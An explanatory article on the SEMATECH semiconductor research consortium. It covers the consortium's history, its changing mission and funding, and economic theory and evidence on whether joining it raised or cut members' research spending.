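# SEMATECH and the evidence on whether research consortia raise or cut their members' research spending

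## What SEMATECH was and why it was founded

SEMATECH (short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) was a research consortium, an organisation through which competing firms jointly pay for research and share the results. Fourteen American chip makers formed it in 1987, and the US Defense Department paid about half of its costs for its first years. It was meant to improve how its members manufactured chips, at a time when Japanese companies were taking over markets that American ones had led. Economists still study it because it was large, because the public paid for much of it, and because some firms in the industry joined while others stayed out, so the two groups can be compared. In the best-known comparison, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they otherwise would have.

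### Making a chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, starts as a small patch on a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, three to six inches across in the 1980s. The manufacturer grows a film of oxide on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive layer. A machine called a stepper shines ultraviolet light through a patterned glass plate to print the outline of a circuit on the coating, a few copies at a time, until the copies fill the disc. Chemicals or reactive gases eat away the oxide along the printed lines. A beam of atoms such as boron or arsenic then strikes the bare silicon and changes how well it conducts electricity. The factory repeats this cycle up to twenty times, aligning each layer with the ones beneath it, then adds metal connections, tests every circuit and saws the wafer into single chips. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989), an official review for Congress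 and the Defense Department, describes this sequence. *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (GAO 1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, puts the typical number of separate steps at more than 100.

A speck of dust or a slightly misaligned stepper can ruin a chip, but most faults show up only in the final tests, and the factory goes on spending money on the chip until then. So profit depends on the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In early production of a complex chip the yield can be as low as 10 or 15 per cent, according to Mayer, and experience can lift it to 80 per cent or more. Webre (1987) reports in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, that raising the yield of 1983 memory chips from 35 to 45 per cent cut the full cost of a chip from $2.14 to $1.78. A wafer of these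 chips cost about $120 to process and test, however many of them worked.

Finding out how to raise yields is expensive because theory offers limited help. Engineers often master a step by trial and error, as Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998) observe in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*. What works on one machine or in one plant may fail in another, so the research needs real machines, real clean rooms and many wafers. A factory cost about $100 million in the mid-1980s and ten times that by the late 1990s. The knowledge also becomes outdated. New generations of memory chips appeared roughly every two and a half years, each with finer circuit lines, and Webre expected the finer lines to require redesigning almost every tool and step.

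Chip makers duplicated much of this work. They bought machines from the same equipment suppliers (which also made materials for chip manufacture), ran into the same defects and looked for fixes in secret. Secrecy made commercial sense because a six-month lead in production was considered substantial. Chip makers were also guarded with their suppliers, partly to protect their chip designs. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that when the companies began to talk to one another, they discovered they were all working on essentially the same problems.

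### Losing ground to Japan

In 1975 US-owned firms made about three-quarters of the world's integrated circuits. By 1986, according to Webre, their share had fallen to 55 per cent, while the Japanese share had risen from 15 to 40 per cent. Merchant producers, which sold their chips on the open market, suffered more than companies such as IBM that made chips for their own computers. Mayer reports that the American merchants' share of the world market fell from 57 to 43 per cent between 1981 and 1986, and that by 1986 only two of them still made the standard memory chip.

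Some of the damage came from a worldwide slump. Between 1984 and 1985, world production fell by 13.2 per cent and American production by 19.4 per cent, so Webre attributed about two-thirds of the American fall to weak demand and the rest to foreign competitors.

American chip plants were less productive than Japanese ones. Moore recalled that American plants got 80 to 90 per cent of their wafers through to the end of the line, against 98 per cent in Japan. Japanese plants turned out two to three times as many wafers in a given time using the same equipment, so better machines cannot explain the whole gap. American firms designed chips well but neglected manufacturing, which Webre's industry sources put at no more than 10 to 15 per cent of the chip makers' research. Spending mattered too, though less in research than in plant. Between 1982 and 1986, according to Mayer, Japanese chip firms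 put more than 30 per cent of their sales into capital spending and about 14 per cent into research, while American merchant firms put in about 15 and 12 per cent.

### A Japanese model, an American law and a military argument

Japan also provided the model for SEMATECH. In the mid-1970s its government, worried about the country's computer makers, set up the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project, in which rival firms worked together on chip manufacturing with public money. Ham and colleagues report that the project, along with parallel work sponsored by the state telephone company, was later credited with enabling Japanese firms to catch up. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, more cautiously describe this as a perception in both Japan and the United States, and they point to a revisionist account that reassesses the projects. That perception shaped SEMATECH, whether or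 not it was accurate.

American firms that wanted to copy the idea worried about antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Moore recalled that this fear had kept chip makers from discussing their work except at certain conferences. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 eased the limits by partially exempting research consortia that registered with the government, and more than 575 had registered by the end of 1995. SEMATECH's planners dropped commercial production from their plan, and its supporters argued that the Act would then cover the consortium. Even with legal permission, firms might not keep cooperating. The industry had designed an earlier joint effort with some of the same goals, Operation Leapfrog, in 1981 and 1982, but it failed once chip sales boomed in 1983.

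The military argument persuaded the federal government to support a consortium. In February 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on 25 chip products and manufacturing processes. It judged Japanese companies to be ahead in 12, American companies to be ahead in 5, and the two to be roughly even in the other 8. American strategy relied on superior electronics to offset adversaries' larger forces, and the board called the growing reliance on foreign parts for advanced weapons "an unacceptable situation". It backed an industry consortium, and in December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to help pay for one. A former Commerce Department official told GAO that the Defense Department was also chosen because no other agency had enough money available.

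### The terms of membership

The fourteen members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell International and Texas Instruments. The budget was about $200 million a year, of which the Defense Department provided up to $100 million. The law capped the combined share of federal, state and local government at half. Members promised full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving.

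Member firms also lent the consortium about 220 of the roughly 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas. These employees stayed for six to thirty months, then took what they had learned back to their companies. In September 1989, GAO counted between 3 and 27 engineers and managers on loan from each company, roughly in proportion to its dues.

SEMATECH did not design chips and could not sell them. It also did not restrict what members spent on research elsewhere, which is the most important of its terms for the evidence on spending. A member could expand, cut or maintain its own research, meaning research it paid for and ran outside the consortium. A member's total research spending is what it spends on its own research plus its contribution to the consortium.

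Only US-owned firms could join. Sources disagree about which Japanese company tried to in 1988. Irwin and Klenow write that the consortium turned down the American subsidiary of Hitachi, whereas Flamm and Wang name NEC. Tech Monitor reported at the time, citing the *New York Times*, that NEC had offered to join and bring some of its manufacturing technology. Robert Noyce, the consortium's new chief, replied that SEMATECH existed for the benefit of American taxpayers and American industry. This report makes NEC more likely, although Hitachi may have approached the consortium separately.

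Dues were 1 per cent of a member's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. According to Webre, the maximum was meant to stop any single company from dominating. The two limits made dues a heavier burden for small firms, relative to their sales. A firm with chip sales of $20 million a year would pay the minimum, which is 5 per cent of its sales, while a firm with sales of $5 billion would pay the maximum, which is 0.3 per cent. If both spent 12 per cent of sales on research, about the industry average, dues would equal more than 40 per cent of the small firm's research budget and 2.5 per cent of the large firm's.

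Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller chip maker that stayed out, became the best-known critic of these terms. Irwin and Klenow report that executives there and at other small firms said they could not afford the dues or do without their best engineers while they spent a year or more in Austin. Decades later, Cypress's founder, T. J. Rodgers, repeated the complaint in a newspaper opinion piece, *Semiconductor subsidies tried and failed*, which says the large companies on the board set the dues too high for Cypress to join. The dues formula supports only part of this complaint. Every firm with sales between $100 million and $1.5 billion paid the same 1 per cent, so the minimum raised the rate only for companies below that range, and raised it sharply only for those far below. Lending engineers may have been the heavier burden, because a small firm has fewer specialists to spare.

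### Spillover, duplication and research intensity

Suppose a chip maker spends $5 million finding out why a new etching machine ruins wafers, and the answer saves it $4 million. The supplier then builds the fix into every machine it sells, which saves rival chip makers another $6 million. Their savings are a spillover, a benefit from one firm's research that other firms get without paying for it. The research saves the industry $10 million and costs $5 million, but a firm concerned only with its own profit wouldn't do it, because it would lose $1 million.

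Webre thought that this problem affected manufacturing research more than chip design, because rivals could easily copy the results of manufacturing research. A study he cites found that firms that introduced a modest improvement on an existing type of chip kept the market lead in about a third of cases, while firms that introduced a radically new chip kept it in three-quarters. Firms therefore had a reason to favour radically new designs over better production.

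Duplication is a different kind of waste. If two firms each spend $3 million testing the same stepper and reach the same result, half of the $6 million buys nothing new. If a consortium runs the test once and splits the cost, each firm pays $1.5 million and learns as much as it would have by testing alone. A second team can still learn something new, though, if it tries a different approach. Webre warned that a common research programme would be less varied than fourteen separate ones and might "guess wrong" for the whole industry. The early plans did put off work on X-ray printing of circuits and on materials other than silicon.

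To compare firms of different sizes, economists use research intensity, which is research spending as a percentage of sales. A firm that spends $120 million on research and sells $1 billion worth of chips has a research intensity of 12 per cent. If its sales rise to $1.2 billion while its research budget stays the same, its intensity drops to 10 per cent, so a fall in intensity does not always mean that a firm has cut its research spending. Irwin and Klenow cite a research intensity of 12.3 per cent for American merchant chip firms in 1989, against 3.1 per cent for US industry as a whole.

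### What the Congressional Budget Office expected

In a September 1987 study for the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office, before Congress voted on the funding, Webre predicted that SEMATECH would raise American spending on commercial chip manufacturing research by about a third. Chip makers were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on this research, and equipment suppliers another $500 million. Webre counted all of the $250 million a year then planned for SEMATECH as an addition to that spending. With the $200 million a year that the consortium actually received, the same calculation gives an increase of 25 to 29 per cent.

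The addition is only right if no firm cut its existing manufacturing research once the consortium began doing some of it. Webre argued that firms had little to cut, because they would never have paid for this work separately when so much of the benefit would go to rivals. The joint programme therefore "need not detract from their other research efforts". But to the extent that firms had already been running the same tests, they could now stop. Webre also conceded that firms might finance part of the increase by doing less research on product design. The study therefore forecast a rise in one kind of research but left open whether the members' total would go up or down.

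Whether membership raised or cut firms' research spending would not by itself show whether SEMATECH did any good. If fourteen companies replace fourteen identical tests with one, they spend less, know just as much, and can put the savings into something new. Companies that abandon a promising line of work because they expect the consortium to cover it also spend less, but they may end up knowing less. An outsider would have trouble telling these cases apart, because a firm's accounts record what it spent on research but not what it learned. The subsidy makes a cut even harder to judge, since a member that spends less while the Defense Department contributes up to $100 million a year may simply be replacing its own money with public money.

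## How its mission changed: the documentary record

SEMATECH's founders planned a shared factory. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), executives from several members and equipment suppliers drew up the first research programme in 1987 and intended to spend more than 80 per cent of the budget inside the consortium. By 1990 more than half of the planned budget was going to outside research, much of it at the members' equipment suppliers. A company that paid dues in both 1988 and 1990 was therefore paying for different things in the two years, which makes it harder to measure how membership affected its own research.

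### The factory in Austin

Engineers name each generation of chip technology after the width of its finest circuit lines, then measured in microns (millionths of a metre). The Austin factory was to demonstrate 0.8-micron lines in 1989, 0.5-micron in 1991 and 0.35-micron in 1993, with a new production line for each. *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer, 1990), the second annual review for Congress, describes the original idea as a consortium that would work like a world-class chip company but would not sell chips. Members would receive complete manufacturing processes that already worked.

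The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supervised the federal grant, doubted that the plan was adequate. Before releasing money in May 1988, it secured SEMATECH's promise to provide a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20 per cent of its budget on research outside the consortium.

The first stage went to schedule. IBM contributed its process for making four-megabit memory chips, AT&T contributed one for a faster type of memory, and in 1989 the Austin factory made chips with 0.8-micron lines. Reason's *DRAM Scam*, a hostile magazine article from 1992, points out that companies had been selling chips with lines that fine since 1986. Brink Lindsey, who wrote it, was a trade lawyer with foreign clients, but he was right that the factory had reproduced what some members already knew. This could still help the others, and Mayer reports that six members planned to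 use the consortium's factory technology in their own plants.

According to Ham and colleagues, SEMATECH changed direction mainly because the later stages required members to share newer secrets, which they did not want to do. A firm that brought its best process to Austin would have given its competitive advantage to thirteen rivals. Mayer also explains that engineers probably need a particular product to make all the steps of a production line work together, so members would have had to supply advanced chip designs as well as the processes for making them. Mayer was unsure they would have agreed. Noyce believed that the consortium could pay for a complete line only by selling the chips it made, which its terms prohibited.

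The engineers settled for a generic 0.5-micron process that matched no commercial chip. It suited demonstrations, but it risked leaving out steps or machines that members needed. T. J. Rodgers of Cypress told Reason magazine that the original plan had been "preposterous", because chip makers learn by making chips in quantity. By the industry's rule of thumb, each doubling of total output cut production costs by about 30 per cent, and a demonstration factory would never make enough chips to achieve those savings.

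### Paying the equipment suppliers

American equipment suppliers' share of the world market fell from 66 per cent in 1984 to 49.5 per cent in 1988, Mayer reports, while the Japanese share rose from 25.8 to 39.3 per cent. In 1989 an internal study found that SEMATECH's members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their most advanced plants from American firms. Members worried about depending on suppliers with ties to their Japanese rivals. Some also complained that Japanese suppliers had withheld advanced machines from them for two years or more, but the evidence was thin. Reason magazine reported that Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola had never had this problem, and that congressional auditors could not verify much of what other companies told them.

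Helping suppliers also let the members cooperate without revealing their own processes, because a better stepper was useful to all of them. In June 1989 the consortium reorganised to handle more outside contracts. Disputes over who would own the results had delayed the first contracts, and only three were in place at the end of that month. Fourteen more followed by the end of the year, as SEMATECH began to negotiate ownership case by case.

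Some contracts paid for new machines and others for improvements to existing ones. To improve a machine, engineers ran it until it failed, found the cause, designed a fix and started again. SEMATECH usually paid 20 to 40 per cent of a project's cost, and its partners paid the rest.

Mayer puts spending on outside research at about $38 million in 1989. The plan for 1990 was $137 million out of a total of $260 million, which included money left over from 1989. GAO reports that about 48 per cent of the 1991 budget went to outside research. By then SEMATECH had already spent heavily on its factory. Of its $990 million in spending for 1988 to 1992, $371 million went to outside research and $349 million to building and running its facilities, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). By 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60 per cent of the factory's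 capacity. GAO's auditors thought SEMATECH might have built a cheaper factory if it had looked carefully at the suppliers' troubles at the start.

GAO interviewed technical executives at seven member companies for *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), and all seven said that the consortium's research had improved their operations. They mentioned methods for testing new equipment, designs for new factories and ways of tracking down defects. Some members also changed which equipment they bought. Motorola had expected to equip a new plant mostly with foreign machines, but chose American ones for almost 80 per cent of the equipment.

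The recovery in American yields is harder to credit to SEMATECH. In 1987, 60 per cent of American chips passed the last electrical test on the wafer, compared with 79 per cent of Japanese ones. By 1991 the figures were 84 and 93 per cent. The market research firm VLSI Research, which compiled the figures, credited the consortium with narrowing the gap. But the gap had already shrunk from 19 percentage points to 9 by 1990, and most of the equipment projects were not due to finish until late 1991 or 1992. Advice on running existing machines could have raised yields sooner, though probably not soon enough to explain why the gap narrowed by five points in 1988, when SEMATECH was still setting itself up.

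SEMATECH's largest bet was on steppers. Between 1988 and 1992 it spent $145 million on printing equipment, mainly with two suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. It planned to buy 15 to 20 GCA steppers and lend them to members, who would run them on their own production lines and report faults. Lens problems delayed GCA's next model. GAO reported in 1992 that both suppliers had closed the technical gap with Japan, but Japanese firms then held more than 80 per cent of the stepper market. GCA's factory closed in 1993 for lack of orders. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the consortium's investment in GCA at $75 million and calls it perhaps its biggest failure.

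### A year's wait for non-members

In 1989 engineers from Cypress visited Westech, a maker of wafer-polishing machines, and noticed a machine in a back room that the company would not show them. Rodgers learned why the following year, when a tax dispute between SEMATECH and a Texas county gave him access to SEMATECH's contracts. Westech had agreed to sell the machine only to SEMATECH members for a year after its normal release. Rodgers told Reason he had seen a similar contract with Applied Materials, a major equipment supplier, and SEMATECH admitted that such agreements had existed. A SEMATECH spokesman defended the clauses, saying members had paid for the technology and should have the first chance to use it.

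By the time the article appeared in 1992, SEMATECH had changed its policy, and suppliers could sell to anyone at any time. Rodgers's complaint to Congress in July 1991, when the consortium was about to ask for more federal money, may have hastened the change. The clause also undermined SEMATECH's effort to keep American suppliers in business, because a supplier that had to turn away customers for a year lost sales it badly needed.

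Under the old clause, a nonmember such as Cypress could have bought an improved polishing machine only after members had used theirs for a year, in an industry where a six-month lead counted as substantial. The new policy let it buy the machine on the same day as Intel, a member. Cypress would pay the supplier's price but no dues, so any value from the improvement that the price did not capture would be a spillover. Members still had the advantage of choosing which machines to improve and trying them first.

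It is unclear how much non-members gained in practice. In 1992, GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium. They generally reported slight benefits at most, although five thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. Many of the improved machines were only just reaching the market at the time, so the interviews provide little evidence about the longer run. The president of VLSI Research warned that other firms would have no reason to join unless members received some specific advantage.

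One such advantage was free equipment. SEMATECH installed new machines in members' plants, and the members tested them in return. According to Reason, Intel received an etching machine worth $1.5 million, $700,000 towards installing it and $1.2 million for evaluating it. The total, $3.4 million, was 23 per cent of Intel's dues for a year. Adding a member's full dues to its own research spending may therefore overstate what it spent, because some of the dues came back as equipment and funding.

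### Three members leave

The move towards suppliers suited large members better than small ones. In 1990 Mayer observed that the largest companies already had advanced manufacturing processes and mainly wanted to preserve American sources of equipment. Smaller members had joined to get those processes. Mayer suggested that some might be reconsidering the cost of membership, and noted that members could first give their two years' notice to leave in December 1989.

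LSI Logic, Micron and Harris all left in 1992 or 1993, according to Ham and colleagues. Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, lists three resignations under 1990, but that date is too early for at least Micron, which had only recently announced its plans to leave when GAO surveyed the members in the first half of 1992. Micron did not answer the survey, but Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected. Both had been more interested in the first strategy of improving manufacturing methods to raise yields and lower costs than in helping suppliers develop the next generation of machines.

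These departures complicate comparisons between members and non-members. If the firms that gained least from the new programme were the most likely to leave, the average benefit among members would rise even if no firm's own benefit had changed.

### A faster cycle

William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, gave it a more specific goal. Under a plan that Benzmiller dates to December 1991, members would bring in a new generation of manufacturing technology every two years instead of every three. Flamm (2009) explains in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that this depended on a roadmap, a shared timetable of the technologies that the next generations of chips would need. Chip makers and suppliers drew up the roadmap together, then put more research into any missing technology that threatened to delay the rest.

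The first official roadmap, in 1994, still assumed gaps of about three years between chip generations. The 0.25-micron generation then arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap called for two-year gaps from then on. Microprocessor prices also fell faster. For a given level of performance, they dropped by about 40 per cent a year between 1991 and 1995 and about 62 per cent a year between 1995 and 1999.

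Flamm gives SEMATECH part of the credit for the shorter cycle. Faster development was a sensible response to intensifying global competition, but Flamm considers it new that competitors openly discussed what research the industry needed and coordinated their efforts to supply it. Flamm helped devise the Defense Department's policy on opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, and so was not a neutral observer. CSIS credits SEMATECH outright with making the shorter cycle possible. Flamm's more cautious view is easier to defend, because the acceleration was worldwide and no group of firms kept to the old pace for comparison.

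The roadmap also gave firms a reason to spend more on research. If each generation costs the same to develop, a firm that completes three in six years instead of two spends 50 per cent more per year. Flamm reports repeated calls to slow the cycle because research and new plants cost so much, but a firm that slowed down alone risked letting its rivals reach the market first. According to CSIS, however, each new generation raised American producers' research spending by 30 per cent before SEMATECH and by 12.5 per cent soon afterwards. These figures do not compare members with non-members, so they cannot show that the consortium was responsible.

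A shared timetable can also lead a whole industry into the same mistake. Ham and colleagues describe how chip makers agreed on a schedule for moving to larger, 300-millimetre wafers, then postponed the move when demand fell in 1997. Suppliers that had kept to the schedule, some of them spending $25 million or more on each machine, ended up worse off than those that had ignored it.

### The end of federal money and the arrival of foreign members

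Sources disagree about when the federal subsidy ended. Flamm says 1996, as do Ham and colleagues, while some accounts say 1997 and CSIS says support stopped after 1993. The earliest date may come from a change in how the government paid. In 1992 DARPA planned to reserve money for SEMATECH for one more year, then make it compete with other organisations for grants. Budget figures from Ham and colleagues show public money covering half of SEMATECH's costs until 1996 and none in 1997, so 1996 is the most likely date. By then the government had contributed roughly $850 million, and members slightly more.

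The American industry's recovery had weakened the case for a subsidy, and Congress had grown more sceptical of aid to particular industries. According to Benzmiller, Spencer himself asked for no more federal money in 1994. SEMATECH cut its budget and now looked abroad for new members.

The move to larger wafers gave SEMATECH a reason to invite foreign companies. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size, and both found that going first cost them more than it was worth. Developing machines for 300-millimetre wafers would probably cost over $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size. In late 1995 SEMATECH set up a subsidiary in which six American companies worked with three European companies, three Korean and one Taiwanese. The subsidiary tested suppliers' machines but, unlike SEMATECH, did not pay to develop them.

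A broader subsidiary, International SEMATECH, followed in 1998. Some of SEMATECH's former supporters in Washington objected that foreign firms would benefit from research funded by American taxpayers, so the new members needed written permission to use unpublished data from the subsidised years. No Japanese company belonged at first. The parent organisation took the name International SEMATECH in 1999 and dropped "International" in 2004. By then, Flamm writes, it was mainly concerned with coordination and standards, and most of the research took place elsewhere. It also offered a cheaper tier of access, which excluded the most advanced work, such as the printing of circuits. NEC, which it had probably turned away in 1988, joined that tier some time after 2005.

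### What membership meant in different years

Statistical studies usually record membership as a yes or a no, so they would count IBM as a member in 1988, 1992 and 1998, even though SEMATECH's programme was different each time.

| | 1988 | 1992 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 American firms | The original firms, with three leaving by 1993 | 10 American firms, joined by 5 foreign ones in a subsidiary |
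| Main activity | A shared factory to prove manufacturing methods | Contracts with American equipment suppliers, alongside the factory | Joint equipment projects, standards and the roadmap |
| When non-members could buy the improved machines | After a year, under some early contracts | At once | At once |
| Federal share of the budget | Half | Half | None |

The change matters because each mission could affect members' own research differently. A successful shared factory would have replaced experiments that members ran in their own plants. Contracts with suppliers might have replaced some of the members' tests, but might also have required new ones, since members had to try out the machines and fit them into their production lines. The average effect of membership over both periods could be near zero even if membership reduced members' own research in one period and increased it in the other.

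Some of the research also moved to suppliers, whose spending a study of chip makers would miss. Suppose a member used to spend $2 million a year fixing its suppliers' machines, and SEMATECH then helps a supplier do the same work. The member's own research spending falls by $2 million, but the industry may be doing as much research as before.

Once non-members could buy the improved machines at the same time as members, they too might change their research in response. If both groups cut their spending by the same amount, comparing them would show no effect.

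### Albany and a planned successor

After federal support ended, SEMATECH received help from the states where it worked. New York's funding drew it away from Texas. It formed a partnership with the University at Albany in 2003 and moved its headquarters there in 2007. After a long decline, it became part of the State University of New York's polytechnic institute in 2015. CSIS blames this decline partly on the loss of federal money and contrasts SEMATECH with IMEC, a Belgian research centre that still received a quarter of its budget from public funds after 40 years.

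The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion for the American chip industry, about $11 billion of it for research. It also called for a new research consortium of companies and public bodies, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. CSIS analysts expected the center to resemble SEMATECH by having a central facility and bringing chip makers together with their suppliers. It would have a larger budget and cover much more than manufacturing, and it could work with foreign partners from the start. The analysts warned that this breadth would make it harder for members to agree on what to do. The government expected the center to support itself after five years, but the analysts thought this very unlikely.

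In August 2025 the Commerce Department declared that its agreement with Natcast, the centre's non-profit operator, was invalid, and it moved to take back up to $7.4 billion.

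## What theory predicts about members' spending

In standard economic models, whether a research consortium raises or cuts its members' research spending depends on how much of the benefit of research reaches rivals and on what the members agree to do together. Irwin and Klenow used a simpler framework to interpret their estimate for SEMATECH, and Flamm and Wang disputed the conclusions they drew from it.

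### Two rivals that plan their research together

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled an industry of two identical firms. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and part of the saving spills over. If a firm's research cuts its own unit cost by $1, it also cuts its rival's by s dollars, where s lies between 0 and 1.

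Three other numbers describe the market. Each extra unit on sale lowers the price by b. Cutting unit cost by x takes gx²/2 in research spending, so a cut twice as large costs four times as much. The market margin, m, is the most any buyer would pay minus the unit cost before any research.

A rival's research helps a firm when spillovers lower the firm's own cost, but it also lowers the rival's cost, so the rival produces more and pushes down the price. In this model, a $1 fall in a firm's own cost raises its output by twice as much as a $1 fall in its rival's cost reduces it. If the rival's research cuts the rival's cost by $1 and the firm's by s dollars, the firm's output therefore changes in proportion to 2s − 1. The research hurts the firm if s is below one half and helps it if s is above.

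Firms that plan their research separately ignore this effect on each other. Firms that plan it together, to maximise their joint profit, take it into account, even though they still compete for customers. Each firm then chooses the following cut in unit cost:

- planning separately: x = m(2 − s) / [4.5bg − (2 − s)(1 + s)]
- planning together: x = m(1 + s) / [4.5bg − (1 + s)²]

The formulas differ in only one term, which is 2 − s in one and 1 + s in the other. The first measures the effect of research on the firm that pays for it, and the second adds the effect on the partner, 2s − 1.

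With m = 1, b = 1 and g = 2, the results are as follows.

| Spillover (s) | Cut in unit cost, planning separately | Cut in unit cost, planning together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Research spending changes by more than these figures because it rises with the square of the reduction in production cost. Cooperation lowers each firm's research spending by 64 per cent at a spillover of 0.2 and more than triples it at 0.8.

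Research spending falls at small spillovers because the partners stop trying to outdo each other, not because they eliminate duplication, since no research in this model repeats any other. Output also falls by about 10 per cent, which leaves their customers worse off. At a spillover of 0.8, output rises by 19 per cent.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also worked out how much research would be best for firms and buyers together. With the same numbers, the best cut in unit cost is 0.47 at the small spillover and 2.37 at the large one, which is more than the firms choose in any of these cases. Cooperation therefore moves research further from the best level when spillovers are small and closer to it when they are large. The original article got part of the ranking for small spillovers wrong. In an erratum with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it and confirmed that separate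 research comes closest to the ideal in that case.

### Sharing results and agreeing on budgets

The partners in this model agree on how much research to do but share no more of their results than before. A consortium normally does share results, which raises the spillover among its members. The erratum treats complete sharing, for instance in a joint laboratory, as a spillover of 1.

Firms can share research results or not, and can set their research budgets together or separately, which gives four possible arrangements. Flamm and Wang compare these by effective research, the amount of research a firm would have had to do itself to produce all the knowledge it has. Citing Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), among others, they report that effective research is lowest when firms share results but set budgets separately, and highest when firms share results and agree on budgets.

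The example above can illustrate this if we change it so that money spills over, with each dollar a rival spends counting as s dollars of a firm's own research. The table sets each firm's spending without cooperation at 100.

| Arrangement | Spending, s = 0.2 | Effective research, s = 0.2 | Spending, s = 0.8 | Effective research, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 100 | 120 | 100 | 180 |
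| Agreed budgets only | 38 | 45 | 264 | 475 |
| Shared results only | 15 | 30 | 59 | 119 |
| Shared results and agreed budgets | 78 | 157 | 310 | 621 |

Sharing alone does badly because it gives each firm two reasons to spend less. An extra dollar of research lowers the rival's costs as much as the firm's own, so it gives the firm no advantage. The firm also receives the rival's discoveries even if it spends nothing itself. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, describe an extreme case in which competition always drives the price down to cost. Customers then receive the whole benefit of any shared saving, and the firms have no reason to pay for research.

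Agreed budgets solve this problem, because each partner pays on the understanding that the other will too. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, Kamien and Zang (1993) restate the result in terms of prices and profits. Firms that share fully and coordinate their budgets charge lower prices and earn higher profits than firms that only share, only coordinate or do neither.

The last row of the table matters most for SEMATECH. At the small spillover, firms that cooperate fully spend 22 per cent less than before and end up with 31 per cent more effective research. At the large spillover, they spend three times as much. So even firms that have bound themselves to fund research jointly can spend less and gain knowledge. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, similarly conclude from an earlier model by Michael Katz that a consortium can benefit society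 while cutting its members' spending, because sharing yields more research per dollar.

These rankings depend on the details of the model. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's original version, where cost savings spill over to other firms rather than research spending itself, agreeing on budgets without sharing results would rank last at the small spillover.

### Where SEMATECH fits

What these models predict for SEMATECH depends on whether spillovers among chip makers were large or small, and the evidence on that is mixed. Katz and Ordover cite a survey in which patents on methods of making semiconductors scored only 3.1 out of 7 for effectiveness, against 4.5 for patents on the products. Weak patents suggest large spillovers, in which case cooperation should raise spending. But secrecy, early leads and production experience also protected chip makers' discoveries, so spillovers may have been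 smaller than the patent scores suggest.

Spillovers probably also differed between SEMATECH's projects, since members could keep their production methods secret but any chip maker could buy a better stepper. If so, when SEMATECH shifted from its shared factory to supplier contracts, it moved towards research with higher spillovers, where the models predict that cooperation raises spending.

The type of partner matters too. Katz and Ordover show that, without knowledge spillovers, joint planning tends to lower research among firms with competing products and raise it among firms with complementary ones. SEMATECH brought together both kinds of partner. Two chip makers may each want the other to do less research, whereas a chip maker and its equipment supplier both gain when the other improves.

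The restraint in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model describes SEMATECH poorly, because partners in the model jointly control all their research. SEMATECH's members agreed only on dues and stayed free to do their own research. Katz and Ordover thought this freedom, together with foreign competition, made it unlikely that members would use the consortium to slow progress. IBM, for example, was already developing 64-megabit memory chips with Siemens, ahead of SEMATECH's schedule, and working with Motorola on X-ray printing. But members may still do less of their own research, because a firm that already receives the consortium's results may find that a separate project no longer covers its fixed costs.

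Flamm and Wang add that most of the models assume every firm in the industry joins, and that none of those they review includes a government subsidy. Not every firm joined SEMATECH, and it received public money until 1996. The models also treat the spillover from a firm's own research as fixed, but SEMATECH may have increased it, since members' engineers worked side by side in Austin.

### The sharing hypothesis

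Irwin and Klenow left competition for customers out of their framework and asked how much own research a member would still need to do. They wrote a member's effective research as:

effective research = own research + (1 + subsidy rate) × usefulness × pool

The pool is the sum of all members' dues. The subsidy rate is the amount the government adds for each dollar of dues, so it equals 1 when the government matches dues in full. Usefulness is how much of a given member's own research a dollar of consortium research can replace. If usefulness is 0.1, a dollar of consortium research is worth as much to the member as 10 cents of its own.

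Suppose that 14 equal members each sell $1 billion of chips a year and spent $100 million a year on research before joining. Each pays 1 per cent of sales, or $10 million, in dues. The dues total $140 million, and government matching doubles this to $280 million of research. With a usefulness of 0.1, this is worth as much to each member as $28 million of its own research. A member can therefore cut its own research from $100 million to $72 million and know as much as before. Including dues, it then spends $82 million, $18 million less than before.

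The matched pool equals 28 per cent of one member's sales, so the member's own research falls by 28 times usefulness, measured as a percentage of sales. Its total spending falls by 1 percentage point less than that, because it now pays dues of 1 per cent of sales. Total spending therefore falls only if usefulness is above 1/28, or about 0.036. Irwin and Klenow also derive an upper limit on usefulness. Members had been spending about 10 per cent of their sales on research, so with a usefulness of 0.36 they would have stopped doing any of their own. They continued to do most of their research themselves, so usefulness must have been well below 0.36.

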